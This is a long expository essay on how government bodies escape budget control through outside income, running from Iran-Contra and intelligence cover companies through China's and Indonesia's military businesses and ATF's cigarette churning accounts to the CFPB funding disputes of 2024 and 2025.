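Two days later he vetoed a foreign relations bill containing a similar provision, section 109, which carried criminal penalties. Bush (1989) noted that many laws barred American aid to communist countries, even reforming ones, although the United States did not object to other countries helping them. If section 109 applied to those laws, it could deter American diplomats from discussing aid to the new governments of Eastern Europe.

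His example was a good one, because Congress may ban aid to avoid paying for something or to stop it from happening, and a general law against seeking outside money treats both bans alike. But the example does not support letting a president seek foreign money for a war that Congress has tried to end.

Bush signed a narrower section 582 the same day. It prohibited giving American aid to a government or person in exchange for an action that US law expressly barred American officials from taking. In his signing statement, Bush (1989) said he would apply it only where both sides understood that the aid depended on the action. He also said it did not apply to laws that "merely limit funding". The Boland Amendment limited funding, so on Bush's reading, section 582 would not have barred officials from offering a country American aid in return for arming the Contras.

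In 1990 the intelligence committees wrote an authorization bill for fiscal 1991 that defined covert action to include any "request" that a foreign government or private citizen carry out a covert action for the United States. Officials could still make such requests, but only after the president signed a finding, which he would normally have to report to Congress.

Bush refused to sign the bill on 30 November, the first time a president had vetoed an intelligence authorization. Bush (1990) complained that nobody could tell which conversations would count as requests, and that foreign governments might avoid some subjects entirely. The committees' chairmen had written to him the day before that preliminary contacts would not count. Bush said his administration's policy was that intelligence services would not ask others to do what his predecessor's executive order barred the services from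 doing themselves. He or a later president could change that policy.

The veto also tested clause (a) of the 1985 law. Congress had already appropriated the agencies' money for the year, and the White House argued that the agencies could spend it without an authorization. The committees' chairmen replied that clause (a) required both an appropriation and an authorization, and that they expected the agencies to obey the conditions in the vetoed bill. According to Conner, National Security Adviser Brent Scowcroft did not challenge this in his answer. Clause (a) was easier to rely on than clause (b) had been in 1986, because Congress knew exactly what money was at stake and the agencies would need more of it the following year.

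By the summer of 1991 the Gulf War had made Bush very popular, and public interest in Iran-Contra had faded. Scowcroft and Senator David Boren, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, negotiated a compromise that dropped the word "request". The House approved it by 419 to 4, as Voteview's *102nd Congress > House > Vote 228* (1991) records. When he signed the act on 14 August, Bush (1991) said he was particularly pleased that it left out the word.

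The 1991 Act kept the weaker rule from 1988. A finding must state whether the president expects any third party outside the government's control to fund the covert action, take a significant part in it, or carry it out for the United States. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had explained that the finding need not name the third party, and that routine help such as landing rights would not count as significant. The intelligence committees can ask for the name, but officials may weigh the request against the need to protect sensitive sources.

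### Three hard cases

The CIA's insurance companies are the easiest case. Clause (c) would now require a finding before the CIA could spend any of the companies' profits on covert action. Clause (d) would allow it to use the money for other intelligence work only if it reported the activity under the agreed procedures. As written, these clauses cover the small, high-risk project that the Church Committee had warned about.

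In practice, the committees would still depend on what the CIA told them. Clause (d) covers types of activity, so the committees could know that the companies pay pensions and buy property without knowing whom a particular payment was for. Section 3094 also does not require an outside audit. A Director who hid a $100,000 operation among the pension payments would be breaking the law, but Congress would have no independent accounts that might reveal the operation.

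The Enterprise's work for the Contras would also need a finding today. Clause (c) applies to every department, agency or entity of the government, and the 1988 committee report specifically included the Executive Office of the President, which contains the NSC staff. North was on that staff and directed the spending, so it would no longer matter whether the missile profits belonged to the United States.

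Clause (b), which bans paying for what Congress has refused to fund, still covers only an "intelligence agency". A president could sign a finding for an operation run by the NSC staff with foreign money, and his lawyers could repeat the dissenters' claim that the NSC is not an intelligence agency. But he would have to report the finding to Congress, which could respond with a more specific ban.

The reporting rules would have done less about the diversion itself, because an official who hides an operation from the president, as Poindexter said he had, will not ask him for a finding.

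The law is weakest when a foreign government pays for an operation directly. Suppose American officials ask a friendly government to support a guerrilla army, and that government pays the army's suppliers from its own account, without American instructions on how to spend the money. The money is not available to any US agency, so no clause of section 3094 applies to it. The early Saudi payments to Calero were close to this case.

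If American officers also secretly trained the army, the training would be a covert action, and the finding would have to mention any outside funding the president expected. If they only asked for money, the vetoed 1990 bill would have required a finding, but the 1991 Act does not clearly require one. The difference between asking for money and directing it may depend on one conversation or one set of bank instructions, and Congress would usually have only the officials' own account of either.

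### Companies for military intelligence

Congress wrote detailed rules for the Pentagon's companies, which it had never done for the CIA's. The 1991 Act allowed the Secretary of Defense to run businesses as cover for collecting intelligence abroad, under sections 431 to 437 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. The businesses may open bank accounts, form corporations, and buy and sell goods.

Lawyers must review each business before the Pentagon authorizes it, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must personally approve all sensitive ones. One office in the Defense Intelligence Agency supervises the businesses. The Pentagon must coordinate them with the head of the CIA, and with the FBI if they operate inside the United States.

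A company may use its income for the "necessary and reasonable expenses" of its own activity, and must send anything left over to the Treasury as miscellaneous receipts. If it earns $3 million and has necessary expenses of $2.6 million, the Treasury gets $400,000. The Pentagon cannot use that money to support a different company or add it to a reserve, as the CIA did with money its companies returned before 1975.

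The law also bars these companies from doing business in the United States to supply the Defense Department, except where their cover requires it. Air America and Southern Air Transport had earned much of their money from military contracts. The restriction makes it harder to use such contracts to turn one appropriation into income for another activity.

A Defense Department organization must audit the companies' earnings at least once a year and promptly send the results to the intelligence committees. By 15 January each year, the Secretary of Defense must report on all the companies, including what they spent from appropriated and nonappropriated funds. He must also notify Congress whenever the Pentagon creates a new company. The yearly report and the return of surplus money resemble the Church Committee's Recommendations 50 and 52, which Congress adopted 15 years later and only for the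 Pentagon.

The main weakness is that the Secretary can waive other laws on hiring, purchasing or the handling of money if obeying them would risk exposing an operation. He must do so in writing and describe the waiver in his yearly report. The auditors also work for the department that owns the companies, so they are still not an outside check.

Congress originally barred the Pentagon from starting any new business under these rules after 31 December 1995, and it has since extended the deadline several times. The deadline does not require existing companies to close, but the Pentagon has to keep returning to Congress for permission to create more, even if the companies pay for themselves. An expiring permission can therefore provide some of the control that a yearly grant does, by making an agency with its own income explain itself.

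### The National Reconnaissance Office's savings

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, accumulated money that Congress had appropriated to it, so it did not need a company or a foreign donor. The government kept the office's existence secret for 32 years before acknowledging it in September 1992, and its budget remained classified.

In September 1995 the *Washington Post* reported that the NRO had built up more than $1 billion in unspent funds without telling its supervisors how much it held. The estimates rose as accountants went through the books, reaching nearly $4 billion by May 1996. In February 1996 John Deutch, the Director of Central Intelligence, and William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, removed the NRO's director, Jeffrey Harris, and his deputy, Jimmie Hill.

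Large unspent balances are normal in satellite programmes. Contractors take years to build a satellite, so Congress usually gives the Pentagon three years to commit money for major purchases, and payments come due even later. The balances become a problem when an office keeps asking for new money without disclosing how much it has left.

Suppose an office receives 100 a year and spends 90, so that after four years it has saved 40. If Congress then cuts the next grant to 60, the office can still spend 100, and the cut has no effect that year. If Congress gives it 60 again the year after, the savings are gone and spending has to fall. Savings therefore delay the effect of a cut, while outside income can weaken every cut for as long as the income continues. Press estimates at the time put the NRO's budget at around $6 billion a year, so $4 billion would have covered about eight months.

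Section 3094 did little to prevent this. Clause (a) controls which activities an agency may spend appropriated money on, and Congress had authorized this money for satellites. Clause (d) did not apply because the money was appropriated. The NRO would have needed to notify Congress before moving the money to a different activity, but section 3094 did not require it to report how much it had saved. Once the committees knew the amount, they could make the NRO use up its savings before granting it more money.

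## Armies and police forces with income of their own, 1979 to 2026

Armies and police forces can often earn money from powers the state gives them. A navy can bring goods ashore without a customs search, and detectives posing as smugglers can sell at a profit. In 1998, China paid its army a surprisingly small sum to give up most of its commercial business. Indonesia ordered a takeover of its army's businesses but did not finish it. The United States licenses some police agencies to run undercover companies and lets agencies benefit from property they seize.

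### China buys out its army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) had run farms since the late 1920s to support its soldiers, and in the 1980s it expanded into hotels, telecommunications and trade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Military-Owned Businesses*, the number of PLA companies peaked at about 20,000 in 1993 and was still 10,000 to 15,000 in 1998.

Mulvenon (2003) explains in *To Get Rich Is Unprofessional* that China's civilian leaders knew the army's businesses bred corruption but could not find the money to replace the income. By 1998 the businesses were also costing the state revenue. Oil sold for 1,500 yuan a ton inside China and 900 abroad, and companies belonging to the army and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, were reportedly smuggling it in. Premier Zhu Rongji is said to have complained at a closed meeting that whenever customs officers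 closed in, "some powerful military person appeared to speak on their behalf".

On 22 July 1998 China's president, Jiang Zemin, who also chaired the commission that commands the armed forces, ordered them to stop all commercial activity. The authorities transferred 2,937 firms to local governments and closed 3,928. The armed forces kept 8,000 to 10,000, so they gave up 41% to 46% of their firms. The ban covered "commerce", meaning business with customers, but not "production", such as farming for the soldiers' own needs. Most of the firms they kept were small, but the air force kept an airline and the logistics department kept 56 factories.

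The army agreed on condition that it received compensation, but it had already weakened its claim by reporting low profits. Before the order, it told Zhu that its companies made a profit of 3.5 billion yuan on revenue of 150 billion. Mulvenon (2001), in *PLA Divestiture and Civil-Military Relations*, notes that the army had understated its profits for years to keep its taxes down. The government used the army's figure and reportedly put only 3 billion yuan of compensation into the 1999 defense budget of 104.65 billion. Press reports had predicted between 15 billion and 50 billion, and officers complained that the civilians had duped them.

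The price looks even lower beside customs receipts, which rose by about 65 billion yuan (41%) in 1999, to 224.2 billion. The government was pursuing smugglers of every kind, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the army's withdrawal. If the withdrawal accounted for even a twentieth of it, the extra revenue covered that year's compensation.

After the buyout, army units that had spent their own companies' earnings had to trust that funds would reach them from Beijing. Senior commanders and combat units mostly supported the order, while logistics officers and regional commands, which stood to lose the most, resisted it. Some units handed over bankrupt companies and hid profitable ones, or passed firms to officers' relatives. An audit in early 1999 found that the military had held back about 15% of its businesses. The Los Angeles Times' *Military Has Given Up Businesses, China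 Says* described many of the first transfers as superficial, with dozens of central officials responsible for thousands of companies.

Even so, the army gave up most of its large commercial businesses. Civilian investigators gained the power to pursue military corruption for the first time, and 23 company executives with the rank of major general or above reportedly fled the country. The army's funding also improved, partly because of an event abroad. NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Yugoslavia in May 1999, while officials were planning long-term budgets, and Mulvenon's interviews suggest that the army got a much more generous settlement as a result.

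Ending the remaining trade took another two decades. In November 2015 the leadership announced a three-year plan to phase out "paid services", such as treating civilians in military hospitals, leasing warehouses and hiring out song and dance troupes. The article *PLA Divestiture 2.0* discusses the plan. In July 2019 the military announced the end of all paid services, according to the Wikipedia article *Business activities of the Chinese military*.

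### Indonesia sets a deadline

Indonesia tried to end its army's businesses with Law 34 of 2004, which gave the government five years to take over everything the military owned and operated, directly or indirectly. *Indonesia military business threatens human rights* (2006), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, describes troops using violence and intimidation to further their business interests. The group's researcher Lisa Misol argued that because the government "doesn't control the purse-strings, it can't really control them".

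The government did not know which businesses it was supposed to take over. In September 2005 the military listed 219 bodies: 25 foundations, 89 companies under them and 105 cooperatives that did business. By March 2006, according to Human Rights Watch, it had reported 1,520 business units. The two lists probably counted different things, but both came from the military, which stood to gain from leaving businesses out.

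The military still had its businesses when the deadline passed in 2009, and the government planned to let it keep them under closer monitoring. In a January 2010 statement carried by Common Dreams (2010), Misol called the planned reforms "totally inadequate" because the law required a takeover, not better supervision.

Human Rights Watch's *Obstacles to Reform* argues that Indonesia would also have to fund its armed forces properly from the budget and control their finances better. A ban on military businesses is hard to enforce without that money. Suppose an army needs 100 to pay and feed its troops, the government grants 60, and military businesses supply the other 40. If the government enforces a ban without raising the grant, the army loses 40% of what it needs. Commanders will look for ways to keep the businesses, and ministers who cannot afford the extra 40 have a reason not to check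 closely whether they do. The army can also reasonably object that the state is taking away income it refuses to replace.

However, the government may not need to replace everything the businesses earn. If officers keep 25 of the 40, only 15 reaches the troops, and a grant of 75 would leave ordinary soldiers no worse off. The officers would still lose 25, so they would resist the buyout anyway. This fits what happened in China, where the strongest resistance came from the people who had managed the companies' money.

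China therefore had other advantages over Indonesia besides the compensation it offered. Officers feared its investigators, and its leaders were willing to go back for what the army had hidden. England's Parliament made a similar bargain with the Crown after 1688, when it restricted the king's own revenue and paid for his government more generously.

### How American police may run a business

Buying out an undercover police business would defeat its purpose, since detectives need to trade with criminals to catch them. Their trade earns money, which belongs in the Treasury under the miscellaneous receipts rule.

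In July 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that this rule applied to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), so the FBI could not use undercover income to offset its costs unless Congress passed a law allowing it. Twenty years earlier the CIA's General Counsel had ruled that his agency's companies could keep their income. The Office of Legal Counsel warned that some FBI operations would have to shrink or stop without undercover income, and it urged Congress to grant an exemption. Its memorandum appears in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to the Senate* (1979).

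Congress granted one, at first for limited periods. The version in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-411* (1984) covered the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration for a single fiscal year. In 1996 Congress made the exemption last until repealed. It now appears in a note to the U.S. Code's *Title 28 § 533*, and the agencies may use it to set up companies, trade commercially and bank the proceeds. The main conditions are:

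- The head of the agency and the Attorney General, or officials they designate, must certify in writing that the arrangement is necessary for the operation.
- The agency may spend the proceeds only on "necessary and reasonable expenses incurred in such operation".
- Once the operation no longer needs the money, the balance goes to the Treasury.
- The agency must audit each operation in detail after it closes and report to Congress within 180 days.
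- Before disposing of a company worth more than $50,000, the agency must report the circumstances to the Attorney General and the head of the GAO, where practicable.

The audit rule does not cover foreign counterintelligence or the smallest operations, which have receipts of up to $50,000 and costs of up to $150,000, excluding salaries. In 1991, Congress used much of the same design for companies run by military intelligence.

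The second condition does the most to protect Congress's control. An operation's profits can cover its own expenses, but not a different investigation that Congress declined to fund. This protection depends on the agency's bookkeeping, though, because the agency decides which expenses belong to which operation and then audits itself.

### The cigarette investigations

In December 2004 Congress extended the exemption to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which used it to investigate cigarette smuggling. Differences in state taxes make this smuggling profitable. When Virginia charged $3 a carton and New York $43.50, a smuggler who took 1,000 cartons north could avoid $40,500 in tax. ATF bought cigarettes, and its agents or informants sold them to suspected smugglers. ATF called these operations "churning" investigations because it could use the proceeds to buy more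 cigarettes for the next sale.

A 2013 audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined income-generating operations, known as churning investigations, at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). It covered 20 of the 36 churning investigations that ATF ran between February 2006 and June 2011, with reported revenues of nearly $162 million. Most of that was not profit, because ATF had to buy the cigarettes it sold.

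ATF's internal rules required its Undercover Review Committee to examine each request to use the exemption. The committee examined none of the 35 requests, because it did not meet between February 2005 and January 2012. Most ATF officials the auditors interviewed did not know the committee existed. Thirty-three of the requests lacked required information, and nine did not clearly identify a suspect. One agent said he had left out names on purpose so that he could pursue whatever came up. Such broad requests undermine the rule that proceeds must stay within one operation, because almost anything can count as part of the operation.

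The Justice Department official who approved the requests discussed each one with an ATF officer and signed it at the end of the meeting. He told the auditors that the statute was vague and that no court had tested it. The department did not monitor the investigations after he signed. ATF had nothing similar to the committee of FBI and Justice Department officials that met every six months to review the FBI's significant undercover cases. The audit did not examine the FBI's accounts, so it does not prove that the FBI's system worked better.

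One investigation, which the auditors called Operation Alpha, had no authorization at all. An informant who owned a tobacco business sold cigarettes to its targets for 18 months and reported these results:

| Operation Alpha, May 2009 to November 2010 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | $14,908,218 |
| Cost of the cigarettes | $9,703,448 |
| Gross profit | $5,204,770 |
| Informant's claimed expenses | $2,586,688 |
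| Informant's "commissions" | $2,372,260 |
| Left for ATF | $245,822 |

ATF received less than 5% of the gross profit. The expenses included all the overheads of the informant's business, not only those that served the investigation. The informant told the auditors that the commissions were simply profit. ATF then put its share into the account of an unrelated investigation, which the statute forbids. This resembles the Enterprise's arms sales in the 1980s, when private partners set their own commissions and took much of the money that officials thought they were raising for a cause.

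Across the 20 investigations, the auditors could not account for 2.1 million cartons, worth over $127 million at retail, out of more than 9.9 million. ATF put the number of missing cartons at 447,218, according to KPBS (2013). It reached this lower figure by assuming that some unexplained bank deposits came from cigarette sales and estimating how many cartons they represented. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General did not accept that the two counts were comparable. Neither count shows that anyone stole the cigarettes, but even ATF's reviewers found a clear lack of internal controls.

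The auditors also found that agents had used the proceeds for unrelated cases and had paid $30,000 to lease a Chevrolet Tahoe for a year, which was 60% of its retail price. ATF's own inspectors had noticed in March 2011 that some purchases could count as augmentation, meaning that they supplemented the agency's appropriation. ATF tightened its rules in 2011 and again in April 2013, when it went back to requiring committee review.

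### The account in Bristol

Agents ran another pool of cigarette money from Bristol, Virginia, which the Inspector General's audit did not cover. At least tens of millions of dollars passed through it before it closed in 2013, according to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by Arkansas Online (2017).

Smugglers distrusted new companies with no track record, so in 2006 an ATF agent, Thomas Lesnak, recruited an established tobacco distributor, Jason Carpenter. Carpenter and his partner, Christopher Small, worked as informants while running a real business. They sold cigarettes to ATF's targets, to ordinary customers, and to people ATF had not yet decided to investigate.

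The second account arose partly from an attempt to follow the rules. Traxler (2018), in *U.S. Tobacco Cooperative Inc. v. Big South Wholesale of Virginia, LLC*, a federal appeals court opinion, traces it to about 2009, when ATF's Chief Counsel advised that agents could put only the proceeds of churning into a churning account. Headquarters officials then gave verbal instructions to put other proceeds into "management accounts", which the informants controlled. The advice kept ordinary sales out of the licensed account but left agents with a second source of money that had none of the license's safeguards.

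Agents across the country used this money for cars, travel, credit cards and property for undercover work, some of it for other agencies. Lesnak directed the spending. According to Arkansas Online, one agent steered hundreds of thousands of dollars in property, electronics and money to his church and his children's sports teams. Carpenter and Small received about $6 million each in less than two years. Payments that large would normally have needed special approval, but officially ATF had paid them nothing.

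Some of the income came at the expense of U.S. Tobacco, a farmers' cooperative that was not under investigation. In 2011 the cooperative bought the informants' business and kept them on with authority to trade on its behalf. In one deal it sold cigarettes for $3 a carton and bought them back for nearly $17, which made almost $600,000 for the secret account. The cooperative later sued the two informants, alleging a $24 million fraud. They replied that they were being blamed for what ATF had done.

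The cooperative's new chief financial officer exposed the arrangement by asking why the warehouse held more of one Paraguayan brand than anyone could sell. In March 2013 the warehouse manager told him about ATF's involvement, and the company's lawyers seized the records. No government auditor had found the account, and Congress learned of it years later.

The sources disagree on whether ATF ever reconciled the accounts. Traxler writes that ATF reviewed the management accounts at the end of operations, left the informants their legitimate earnings and expenses, and forfeited the rest to the government. Arkansas Online reports that Lesnak expected the government to balance the books but that this never happened. The Justice Department acknowledged that only the company's bookkeeper had audited the account, using QuickBooks. The department's admission deserves more weight, because the court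 was deciding whether the informants had the legal immunity of federal employees and took its description largely from ATF's own statements. ATF may have divided up the money without anyone checking the totals.

The informants helped to prosecute more than 100 people and secure tens of millions of dollars in forfeitures, but ATF eventually conceded that it had no legal justification for the account. In June 2017 Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask for the account's records and for evidence of any discipline (Grassley, 2017). By September, court records showed no sign that ATF had punished anyone. Lesnak had retired on his pension, and another agent involved had been promoted.

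The license failed at ATF because nobody outside the agency checked that it kept to the conditions. The agency's income made the problem worse, since an agent who needed a car could ask Bristol for one without explaining the case to headquarters.

### Keeping what the police seize

Civil asset forfeiture lets the government take property it links to a crime. The government brings the case against the property, often without convicting the owner. Many American police agencies benefit from what they take. The U.S. Code in force in June 2026 allows a Justice Department fund to reimburse participating federal agencies for "investigative costs leading to seizures".

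This makes some investigations cheaper for an agency than others. Suppose two cases each cost $50,000, and one leads to a cash seizure while the other leads to the arrest of a violent offender with no assets. If the fund repays the cost of the first case, the agency pays only for the second. An agency with a tight budget then has a reason to prefer cases like the first, even if the public would prefer the second and Congress has not ordered the agency to change its priorities.

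In *Finders Keepers* (2007), the economists Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson tested whether police respond to such incentives. They used data on police seizures and county spending to compare places with different rules and finances. They found that local governments responded to seizures by cutting the money they gave the police, especially when their own finances were poor. The police responded to what they could keep after these cuts, rather than to the share set by law.

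Their result shows an overseer taking back some of its control. If a police force seizes $100,000 and the county cuts its grant by $100,000, the force gains nothing, so it has no financial reason to seize more. But the county gains $100,000, so it may want the seizures to continue. An overseer that profits from a body's outside income is less likely to restrain how the body earns it.

*To Serve and Collect* (2019), by Michael Makowsky, Thomas Stratmann and Alex Tabarrok, compared arrests in places with and without budget deficits, under state laws that made it easier or harder for officials to keep forfeited property. Where keeping it was easier, deficits were associated with more drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people, and more seizures alongside those arrests, but not with more drug arrests of white people. States with different forfeiture laws may also differ in other ways, which weakens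 any claim about cause. Still, general differences in crime or policing would not easily explain why the pattern appears when local governments are short of money and the law lets officials keep what the police seize.

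## Regulators and presidents with money outside annual appropriations, 2010 to 2026

Congress has exempted some regulators from its yearly budget vote to protect their decisions from political pressure. The most disputed example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal laws protecting borrowers and bank customers. The Supreme Court upheld the bureau's standing source of money in 2024, but in 2025 the bureau's acting director refused to request any.

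President Donald Trump's administration also handled money from a private donor and from Venezuelan oil sales. These sums raised the separate question of when outside money becomes public money that only Congress can release.

### Why Congress gives a regulator its own income

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, funds itself with interest on the securities it owns and fees it charges banks for services. Its Board of Governors covers its own costs with a levy on the 12 regional Reserve Banks. The usual argument for this arrangement is that politicians facing an election may want lower interest rates even if they push up prices later, and a central bank that needed those politicians to approve its budget would find it harder to refuse.

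*Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes how the Federal Reserve distributes its earnings. The Reserve Banks pay their expenses, then pay dividends to their shareholders, then fill a capped reserve, and send the rest to the Treasury.

Congress created the CFPB in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis of 2008, and gave it 18 existing consumer protection laws to administer. In the Supreme Court's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Congress kept the bureau out of the annual appropriations process to guard against the risk that powerful firms the bureau supervises would capture that process. If a regulator depends on annual appropriations, a lender that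 dislikes a rule can persuade a few members of an appropriations subcommittee to cut funding for the office that enforces it, instead of having to persuade Congress to repeal the rule.

Standing funding also changes what happens when Congress does nothing. An annual appropriation ends unless both houses renew it, so either house can stop the money by refusing to act. The CFPB's funding continues until both houses pass a bill to change it and the president signs the bill or Congress overrides a veto.

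Under Dodd-Frank, the CFPB's director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings", up to a cap. The original cap was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. In fiscal 2022 the cap was about $734 million, and the bureau requested $641.5 million. The bureau may keep and invest what it does not spend, and by September 2022 it had saved nearly $340 million. The act exempts the money from review by the appropriations committees, so Congress gave up its yearly vote on the bureau's funding and a regular source of information.

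### The Supreme Court's definition of an appropriation

In 2017 the CFPB issued a rule that restricted how payday lenders could take repayments from borrowers' bank accounts. Two trade associations sued, arguing among other things that the bureau was spending public money without an appropriation. A federal appeals court accepted that argument in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision by seven votes to two on 16 May 2024.

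Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned in three steps:

1. The Appropriations Clause applies to the CFPB's money, because any surplus at the Federal Reserve would otherwise go to the Treasury.
2. An appropriation is any law that names a source of public money and lets officials spend it on stated purposes.
3. Dodd-Frank names a source, the Federal Reserve's combined earnings, and a purpose, the bureau's expenses. It is therefore an appropriation.

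Thomas based the second step partly on English history. After 1688 Parliament usually granted money for limited periods and particular purposes, but it granted the civil list, which paid for the royal household and civil government, for the monarch's life. Many grants also allowed "any Sum not exceeding" a stated amount, so the Crown could spend less.

The first US Congress used similar wording. In 1789 it appropriated up to $216,000 for the civil list and up to $137,000 for the War Department. It also let some agencies fund themselves from the money they collected, without a yearly appropriation. Customs collectors charged $2.50 for the arrival of each large ship, and the Post Office used postage to pay for carrying the mail.

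The customs example supports Thomas's reading of the Constitution better than it supports the policy, because collectors later kept a large share of the duties and Congress responded with the miscellaneous receipts rule of 1849.

The lenders objected that the CFPB's funding had no end date. Thomas replied that the Constitution limits appropriations for armies to two years and sets no explicit limit for other purposes. Justice Elena Kagan added in a concurring opinion that Congress had passed 138 standing appropriations by 1880 and that no federal bank regulator depends on ordinary appropriations. By fiscal 2022, spending that needed no periodic appropriation made up nearly two-thirds of the federal budget.

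Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that the CFPB had "a degree of financial autonomy that a Stuart king would envy". He thought the early examples were too different from the bureau. Congress had given the Post Office and the customs service narrow tasks, set their fees in detail and made them send any surplus to the Treasury. The CFPB has broad powers, chooses how much to request, keeps its surplus, and draws on money that another body earned from other people. Alito accepted that some of these features had precedents but argued that no earlier agency had combined them all.

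That comparison goes too far, because Charles I collected ship money without any statute, while the CFPB had a statute and a cap. Alito's stronger objection was that the majority's definition requires neither a time limit nor a maximum sum. Under that definition, Congress could apparently let an agency draw any amount indefinitely from any named source. The government's lawyer had conceded that private sources could fund an agency entirely.

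Thomas did not really deny this. He answered that the Appropriations Clause limits how money leaves the Treasury and is not the source of Congress's power over money. He left open whether other parts of the Constitution might restrain Congress. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that supported the bureau, makes the related point in its *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* that Congress is using its power of the purse when it grants dedicated funding.

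This is true of the Congress that passes the law, but later Congresses are in a weaker position because they need a new statute to take back money that a single house could once have withheld. The decision therefore protects Congress from an executive that spends without a law, but it does little to protect later Congresses from funding laws already in place.

### Congress lowers the cap

A year later, Congress lowered the CFPB's cap from 12% to 6.5% of the same 2009 figure in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. In 2022, the lower cap would have reduced the maximum from $734 million to about $398 million, or by 46%.

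One party held the presidency and both houses of Congress at the time. Under divided government, a president who supported the CFPB could have vetoed the change. If the bureau had instead depended on annual appropriations, one hostile house could have refused to renew them. Standing funding therefore protected the CFPB better against a partial change of political control than against a complete one.

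### The director who would not ask

The new cap still left the bureau entitled to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But under Dodd-Frank the director must request the transfer, and Russell Vought had become acting director in February 2025. He was also Trump's budget director, and Trump had vowed to eliminate the bureau. On 10 February Vought told employees to stop all work.

Congress originally allowed a president to remove the CFPB's director only for serious failings, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Seila Law v. CFPB* in 2020. Alito warned in 2024 that a president could now use the threat of removal to decide how much money the director requested. He worried that a president would spend the money without Congress's control, but under Trump the same power let the executive leave it unspent.

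Starting in February 2025, the administration denied the CFPB new money, according to Reuters. The bureau could continue operating for the rest of the year because it still had money available. Its right to keep unspent funds, which Alito had criticized as a way to avoid control by Congress, helped it survive its own leadership's efforts against it long enough for the courts to act.

### Whether the Federal Reserve had any "combined earnings"

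In November 2025 the administration gave a legal reason for not asking the Federal Reserve to fund the CFPB. The Federal Reserve had been profitable every year from its start in 1914 until 2022. It then raised interest rates to fight inflation, and the interest it paid to banks and other depositors exceeded its income. Vought asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the CFPB could draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings" when the Federal Reserve was losing money. On 7 November the office concluded that "earnings" meant profits, so there was nothing to draw.

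The argument began outside the government, when the retired Harvard law professor Hal Scott made it in the *Wall Street Journal* five days after the Supreme Court upheld the CFPB's funding in 2024. Companies that the bureau was suing then took it up. The bureau opposed them in court that year but reversed its position under Vought.

There were three possible readings. Suppose the Federal Reserve takes in 100 and pays 15 in running costs, dividends and similar items, plus interest of 60 in a good year or 110 in a bad one.

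| Meaning of "combined earnings" | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue (the CFPB's position in 2024) | 100 | 100 |
| Revenue minus interest paid (the Office of Legal Counsel) | 40 | −10 |
| Revenue minus all these payments (the companies in court) | 25 | −25 |

The Office of Legal Counsel relied on dictionaries and accounting practice, in which a business's earnings usually mean its profits. It also noted that an early House version of Dodd-Frank would have given the CFPB funding equal to a fixed share of the Federal Reserve's total expenses without naming a source, but Congress chose to name one. Profits must have looked like a safe source, since even in 2008 they were more than 160 times the bureau's first full-year budget of $242 million.

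This argument about the word "earnings" is reasonable but fits the law's purpose badly. Congress wanted the CFPB to have steady funding after a financial crisis. In a brief published by the law firm Gupta Wessler (2025), the union representing the bureau's employees and other plaintiffs argued that the new reading would force the Federal Reserve to choose between raising interest rates and funding the bureau. The Office of Legal Counsel admitted that the Federal Reserve had kept paying the bureau during its losses. The office treated these payments as a mistake, but they were consistent with how both the Federal Reserve and the bureau had understood the law.

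In a *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Brief* (2025), former Federal Reserve officials argued that the Federal Reserve had combined earnings even under the Justice Department's definition. When its costs exceed its income, it stops sending money to the Treasury and records the shortfall as a "deferred asset", which it pays down from later income. That asset had recently begun to shrink, which suggested that the Federal Reserve was making money again.

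The administration said the CFPB should ask Congress for an appropriation instead. On 20 November Vought told Trump and Congress that the bureau would not have enough money for the year. But *CFPB Funding Sophistry from the Office of Legal Counsel* (2025), a post on the legal blog Credit Slips, objected that the law lets the bureau seek an extra appropriation only if it needs more than the 6.5% cap allows. On that reading, the bureau would get no money in a year of Federal Reserve losses and could not ask Congress for any.

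The administration also suggested that the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend more than Congress has made available, would restrict the bureau's work once its balances ran out, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal district court clarifies CFPB injunction, rejects OLC funding theory* (2025). Congress had passed the act to control agencies that overspent, but the executive could have used it to close an agency that Congress had already chosen to fund.

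### The courts order the bureau to request money

The union and its allies had sued in February 2025. On 28 March Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued a preliminary injunction to keep the CFPB in existence while the case continued. It barred officials from halting the agency's work by a stop-work order, forced leave "or any other means". An appeals panel threw out the injunction in August, but in December the full appeals court set aside the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case. Parts of the injunction stayed in force throughout.

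On 30 December, in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025), Judge Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the new meaning of "combined earnings" and the government's claim that funding was about to "lapse". She wrote that any shortage was "the intended result of the defendants' own actions" and that refusing to request money was another way of stopping the bureau's work. Fortune (2025) reported that the money would probably have run out within days.

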